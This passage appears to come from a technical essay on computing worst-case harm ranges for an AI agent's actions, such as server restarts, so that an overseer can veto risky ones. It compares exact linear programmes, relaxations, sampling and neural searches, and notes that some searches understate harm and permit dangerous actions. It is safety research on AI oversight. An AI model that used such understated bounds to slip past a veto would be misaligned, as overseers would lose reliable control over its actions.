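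A predictable choice may still be harmful. If grounding holds, the real environment is one of the compatible models, so any action the overseer can exclude is in fact worse by the AI's measure of utility. But that measure may leave out what the overseer cares about most. For example, an agent that counts only outages will restart the server when the cache was on in 98 per cent of training cases, even if a failed restart also wipes the disk. The overseer can predict that restart with certainty, and should block it if the lost data matter more than the outages the restart prevents.

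## The cost of computing the compatible set

For problems much larger than the server example, calculating a harm range for every action an AI system might take can require more computing time than anyone has. However, an overseer does not need to list every model in the compatible set. The worst-case rule uses only the highest harm probability for each action, and the veto rule depends only on whether that probability is above the threshold.

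Forbidding an action can therefore be much easier than permitting it. With a veto threshold of 0.1, the agent can forbid a restart based on the hidden-signal model alone and stop searching. To permit an action, it has to show that no model in the set exceeds the threshold, including models it has never examined.

### Counting the unknowns

A linear programme over response types has one unknown for each type. Suppose an instrument has l values, there are two possible actions, and the outcome has n values. A response type specifies which action would follow each value of the instrument (2^l possibilities) and which outcome would follow each action (n² possibilities). The programme, as Boushehrian and colleagues set it out, therefore has 2^l × n² unknowns, but the data provide only 2 × l × n frequencies.

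| Instrument values | Outcome values | Unknowns | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 800 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 102,400 | 200 |
| 30 | 2 | about 4.3 billion | 120 |

Ordinary software can handle a programme with 102,400 unknowns. The programme in the last row could arise if the server's owners randomised among 30 prompts instead of using one, and it would be hard even to store on a computer.

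The number of response types grows faster when several variables can influence one another and hidden causes can link them all. *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) considers variables in a fixed order, where each may depend on all the earlier ones. A response type then specifies each variable's value for every combination of the earlier variables' values. If every variable is two-valued, there are 8 response types for two variables, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and about 2.1 billion for five.

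A faster algorithm for linear programming does not remove this obstacle, because the number of steps still depends on the size of the programme. With 60 prompts, the programme has more than 10^18 unknowns, so an agent could not write it down or solve it.

### Counting the graphs

When the causal graph is uncertain, the agent may have to repeat the calculation for every graph in a Markov equivalence class. The largest classes arise when every pair of variables is directly connected, because the data then contain no independences that would reveal an arrow's direction. Each ordering of the variables gives one graph, with every arrow pointing from an earlier variable to a later one. Ten variables therefore give 10! = 3,628,800 graphs, and 20 give about 2.4 × 10^18.

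The compatible set is much easier to compute when the graph is sparse. If ten variables form a chain in which no two arrows point into the same variable, the compatible set contains only ten graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting point. The difficulty can therefore depend more on the number of connections than on the number of variables.

The local method of Maathuis and colleagues needs only one regression for each possible set of parents. In the fully connected class with ten variables, any subset of the other nine could be the parents, so the method runs 2^9 = 512 regressions instead of enumerating 3,628,800 graphs. With 30 variables, it would still need about 537 million regressions.

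*Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks* (Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding the most plausible graph in which the effect is identified, which an analyst might try in order to avoid the range, is an NP-complete problem. Nobody has found a fast method for every case of an NP-complete problem. Such a method would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

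The answer may also be a poor guide to action. In one example, the most plausible suitable graph has a probability of only 0.081. Another has a probability of 0.049, but its formula for the effect stays valid if some of its arrows are missing. Counting those simpler graphs, the graphs in which the first formula is guaranteed to hold have a total probability of only 0.09, and those for the second have a total of 0.10. An agent that relied on either formula would ignore graphs that account for most of the probability.

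### When the programme is not linear

Knowledge about hidden causes can greatly narrow a harm range but also make it harder to compute. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example that we can read as a server problem. An action affects outages only through the load on the server. A hidden cause may influence both the action and the load, but it is unrelated to the other causes of outages.

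1. The natural bounds show that the action changes the probability of a high load by between −0.40 and 0.60.
2. A high load raises the outage probability from 0.4 to 0.6, an increase of 0.2.
3. The action therefore changes the outage probability by between 0.2 × −0.40 = −0.08 and 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12.

If the agent ignores the independence and lets one hidden cause influence all three variables, the range widens to between −0.48 and 0.52. These are the natural bounds for the action and the outage, so recording the load has not narrowed them.

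This example still needs only a linear programme, because the data determine how the load affects the outage rate. The problem becomes harder, even with the same graph, if the overseer asks how many outages the action causes that would not have happened otherwise. That question concerns the same server under two different loads, and the data do not show how its responses to them are related. The calculation then multiplies one unknown distribution by another. Three or more unknown distributions can give a polynomial programme, which may have many local maxima below the global maximum.

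Bellot gives tests, based on the graph and the question, for when a single linear programme yields the sharp range for every dataset in which all combinations of values occur. The tests cover graphs in which each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes; the case of three or more remains open. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) had earlier described a narrower class of graphs and questions for which linear programming always gives sharp bounds. Outside that class, its method still gives valid bounds, but they may be wider than necessary.

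### What the hardness results rule out

Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, prove that computing the result of an intervention on a partly specified causal model is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even for a single variable on a polytree (a graph with no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored), although many problems that are hard on general graphs become easy on polytrees. In their tests, exact computation was practical only for models with fewer than ten nodes.

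One might still hope for a formula that someone derives once and then applies to any dataset, as with the natural bounds. Boushehrian and colleagues show that for an instrument this formula has to be extremely long. They study the average difference in outcome between two actions, and their argument uses the dual of the linear programme:

1. The bound from each admissible dual solution is a weighted sum of the observed frequencies. The set of admissible solutions is the same for every dataset.
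2. The sharp lower bound is the largest of these sums, and one of the corners of the admissible region always attains it. A formula can therefore take the maximum over the corners.
3. For each corner, there is some dataset on which it does better than all the others. A formula that leaves that corner out gives too wide a range for that dataset.
4. The number of corners is therefore the number of terms the formula needs.

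When the instrument has two values and the outcome has n, the formula has exactly 5 × 4^(n−1) − 2^(n+2) + 4 terms, which is 8 for n = 2 and 325,636 for n = 9. When the instrument has l values, the formula provably needs at least l × ((l−1)^(n−1) − (l−1)) terms. This lower bound is zero, and so uninformative, when l = 2, but it is about 3.9 billion when l and n are both 10.

This result rules out short formulas, but not fast calculations. The problem with ten instrument values and ten outcome values has 102,400 unknowns, but software can solve it for any particular dataset because it searches for the best corner without listing the rest. An agent that needs the range for one dataset may therefore have an easy problem even when the general formula is very long. NP-hardness also concerns the hardest cases, which may not include the one an agent faces.

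Some counterfactual quantities, such as the share of people an action harms, also have closed-form bounds. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that known bounds of this kind are sharp for any number of possible actions and outcomes. The bounds combine trial data with observational records and require no further assumptions.

### Ranges that are valid but too wide

When the exact calculation is too slow, the agent can solve a relaxation, which is an easier problem whose range is certain to contain the correct range. Ignoring the independence in the load example is a relaxation because it adds models to the set without removing any.

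Rossetto and Antonucci relax the problem by dropping the causal graph and assuming only the order of variables that the question implies. Asking what would happen to Y if someone changed X, for example, implies that X comes before Y. Only the log entry a response type produces and whether it makes the event in question happen then matter, so they merge all the types that agree on both. For a server restart, the eight combinations of action and response type merge into six groups. With more variables, the number of groups for a single question grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible log entries, which is far smaller than the number of types.

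They apply the method to historical admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, to bound the direct effect of an applicant's gender on admission, excluding any effect through choice of department. The 294,912 types merge into 60 groups, and the effect lies between −0.691 and 0.688. A standard analysis that assumes a full causal graph gives a single figure of 0.043. The wide range is sharp if only the order is known. Independence assumptions can narrow it, but each one adds a distinction that the merging has to preserve. Under the strictest combination they tried, no types could merge, so the programme again had all 294,912 unknowns, and the range was still −0.489 to 0.637.

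The Berkeley example also shows why an agent should not bound the parts of a problem separately and add the results. The direct effect is a sum of six terms, one for each department, minus an admission rate. The highest possible values of the six terms add up to 2.63, and subtracting the lowest possible admission rate of 0.312 leaves an upper bound of about 2.32. This bound is valid but useless, since the effect cannot exceed 1. The joint calculation gives an upper bound of 0.688 because no single model maximizes all six terms at once.

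Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings*, start with a relaxation and tighten it for as long as time allows. They turn the causal question into a polynomial programme and apply a method called branch and bound. To find the highest harm, a method of this kind does the following:

1. Divide the space of possible models into regions.
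2. For each region, use a relaxation to calculate a level of harm that no compatible model in the region can exceed.
3. Look for actual compatible models and record the highest harm among them.
4. Discard every region whose ceiling is no higher than that recorded harm. Divide the remaining regions further and repeat.

While the program runs, the true maximum lies between the highest harm found so far and the highest remaining ceiling. Duarte and colleagues can therefore guarantee that their range contains the true harm even if someone stops the program early. The program also reports how much too wide the range could be.

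Deciding whether to veto an action may not require the exact maximum harm probability. Suppose that, after an hour, the program has found a compatible model in which the action has a harm probability of 0.58, and has proved that no compatible model exceeds 0.66. The agent can already forbid the action if the threshold is 0.5, or permit it if the threshold is 0.7. It needs to compute further only if the threshold lies between 0.58 and 0.66, and if it runs out of time, it can hand the decision back.

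Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, tested this software on artificial problems with known answers. The software found the exact range for simple instruments. On a graph with an extra proxy variable, it did not finish, and the ends of its range were off by 0.02 to 0.03 on average. On a graph with an intermediate variable, they were off by 0.14 to 0.17. Both ranges were too wide, as the guarantee implies. *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds* (2023) offers a faster heuristic that also guarantees a range containing the exact one.

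A range that is too wide leads to caution under a veto if rejecting an action is safe, but it can lead to harm when every option is risky. Suppose the engineer's 20 per cent limit is correct, so restarting the server has an outage probability of at most 0.14. If the agent cannot include this limit in its calculation and uses 0.62 instead, the worst-case rule makes it leave the server alone, even though doing so may have an outage probability of 0.46.

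### Searches that can miss the worst model

An agent can also generate many compatible models and report the lowest and highest harm among them. This range may be too narrow, as with any search that can miss the worst model.

Random sampling misses more of the true range as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose the 60 per cent of cases in which the operators held back fall into ten equally common kinds. Nobody knows the outage rate for a restart in any of them, so the agent draws each of the ten rates at random between 0 and 1. The true range for restarting is still 0.02 to 0.62, but the highest value requires all ten rates to be 1. A thousand such models would typically cover only about 0.15 to 0.49. With a hundred kinds, the models would agree more closely, covering about 0.26 to 0.38, even though the logs contain no additional information. A veto at 0.4 would then permit the restart.

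In this example, a linear programme would find 0.62 at once. For problems that are too large or not linear, Zaffalon and colleagues generate compatible models by expectation–maximisation. The algorithm starts with a random distribution over the hidden causes. It calculates how probable each hidden cause is for every record, re-estimates the distribution from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The final model is compatible if it fits as well as the data allow. The researchers run the algorithm from many random starting points and take the lowest and highest answers.

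In tests on 101 artificial models with 5 to 19 variables, the algorithm's error with fewer than 200 runs was usually less than a tenth of the width of the range. No exact answer was available for the larger models, so their error was measured against an estimate from more than 300 runs of the same algorithm. That comparison would not reveal a dangerous model that every run misses.

The stopping rule assumes that the answers from different runs follow a beta distribution scaled to the true range. Under this assumption, nine identical answers make it about 99 per cent probable that the quantity has only one possible value. But if nearly all starting points lead to harmless models, nine runs could agree even when a harmful model exists. Agreement is therefore much better evidence for a researcher ranking possible treatments than for an agent deciding whether an action could be catastrophic.

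The method is useful for ranking interventions. In a study of terminally ill cancer patients, one hidden variable had 65,536 possible states, which made exact methods impractical. After 160 runs, which took about 75 minutes, the researchers estimated that in 30 to 31 per cent of cases, home assistance would decide whether a patient dies at home or in an institution. Making the patient more aware of the prognosis would do so in only 3 to 10 per cent. A modest error in these ranges would not change the ranking.

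Zaffalon and colleagues also warn that a search can exclude the true model by fitting the records too exactly. In their example, the true value of a counterfactual probability is 0.15, but the upper bound computed from 700 patient records is 0.015, because chance variation produced frequencies that the true model cannot match exactly. They describe such records as "not at all unlikely", but this seems wrong. In their true model, 53 per cent of untreated women recover, but only 13 out of 120 do in the records, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The general warning still holds for small samples. The remedy is to consider every data distribution within the sampling error, as Rahman and colleagues do.

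Neural networks can search for the extremes directly. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues use one network for each mechanism and train them all to minimise

mismatch with the data + λ × effect of the action.

A positive λ pushes the networks towards models with a low effect, and a negative λ pushes them towards models with a high effect. In theory, the effect approaches the corresponding end of the true range as λ approaches zero, but training becomes unreliable when λ is very small. The researchers therefore train at four values further from zero on each side and extrapolate linearly to zero. In one test, the true range was −0.427 to 0.361, and this procedure gave −0.430 to 0.363. Taking the effects directly from the trained networks gave about −0.450 to 0.388. This range is too wide because the networks did not match the data exactly, so it includes effects that no compatible model has.

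The new method's average errors across four types of problem were between 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.04 to 0.19 for two earlier neural methods. These figures measure the size of each error but not its direction, so an overseer cannot tell whether a neural estimate of the highest possible harm is too high or too low.

| Method | Likely error | Effect on a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, including unfinished branch and bound | range too wide | may forbid an acceptable action |
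| Sampling or repeated expectation–maximisation | range too narrow | may permit a dangerous action |
| Neural search with an imperfect fit | either | either |

An agent can combine the methods. It can forbid an action if any search finds a model that fits the data and predicts too much harm, but it needs a relaxation or an exact calculation to justify permitting one.

### Missing and spurious hypotheses

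Bengio's distinction between false ("spurious") hypotheses and missing ones also applies to these methods. A relaxation has the same effect as adding spurious hypotheses, because it treats some incompatible models as possible. A limited search has the same effect as leaving out hypotheses.

Spurious hypotheses are easier to correct than missing ones. The system can generate a hypothesis, check it against the data and train the network to make it less probable if the check fails. It can't check a hypothesis that it never generates. In the system that Bengio proposes, the same network also helps to choose actions and to reject the harmful ones. If the network misses the hidden-signal model, it may recommend restarting the server and then fail to reject that action.

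To direct the search towards danger, Bengio proposes that the system assume the action has caused harm and draw hypotheses that could explain it, instead of drawing them according to plausibility alone. This method is better at finding a single dangerous theory than at finding a danger that depends on many unknowns. If the outage rate for restarts against the signal is a single unknown, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average outage probability among the sampled models rises from 0.32 to 0.41. If there are ten separate unknown rates, it rises only to 0.33, because one outage is weak evidence about any of them.

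He also hopes that safety guarantees will converge to an exact upper bound on risk as computing power grows. This is reasonable to expect of branch and bound, because more time can only tighten the range, but with neural searches it depends on whether the training works. When Zhu, Amruth and colleagues widened the networks in the two earlier methods, the estimated ranges became less accurate, which they attribute to unstable training.

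### Plans with many steps

An agent that looks after a server makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situations it faces later. A Markov decision process models this as a set of states, such as "running normally" or "low on memory", and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. Robust planning means choosing the plan with the best worst case when these probabilities are uncertain.

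With 20 states and two actions, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to assign an action to every state. The planner can avoid comparing them all if the true probabilities in one state place no limits on those in any other, a condition planning theorists call rectangularity. It can then work backwards from the final step. For each action in a state, it finds the worst probabilities within that state's range, using the values it has already calculated for the next step. It then keeps the action with the better worst-case value. This requires solving only 40 small worst-case problems at each step.

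Causal ambiguity often violates the condition, because the same unknown mechanism operates in many states. Suppose the engineers know that restarts are dangerous either by day or by night, but not which. The outage probability of a restart is 0.60 in the dangerous period and 0.02 in the other. A plan with one restart by day and one by night has an expected total of 0.62 outages, whichever period is dangerous. A planner that treats the two periods separately uses 0.60 for both and calculates a worst case of 1.20.

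That planner also fails to learn. An outage after the daytime restart is 30 times as likely if days are the dangerous period, so it is strong evidence that restarting at night is safe. But if the uncertainty separates by state, experience during the day gives no information about the night, and the worst case for the second restart remains 0.60.

When uncertainty about one state is connected to uncertainty about others, a planner that takes the connection into account can't choose an action from the current state alone, because earlier outcomes also contain relevant information. With two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible histories after ten steps. Robust planning under this kind of uncertainty is NP-hard in general.

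An agent that lacks the compute for this calculation can still treat the states separately. This is another relaxation, so it never understates a given plan's worst case, as long as each state's range is valid. But the agent may reject good plans, and the excess caution can build up with every step. Planning with a few sampled causal models would preserve the connections between states and take much less computation, but the agent would be unprepared for any danger that appears only in a model outside the sample.
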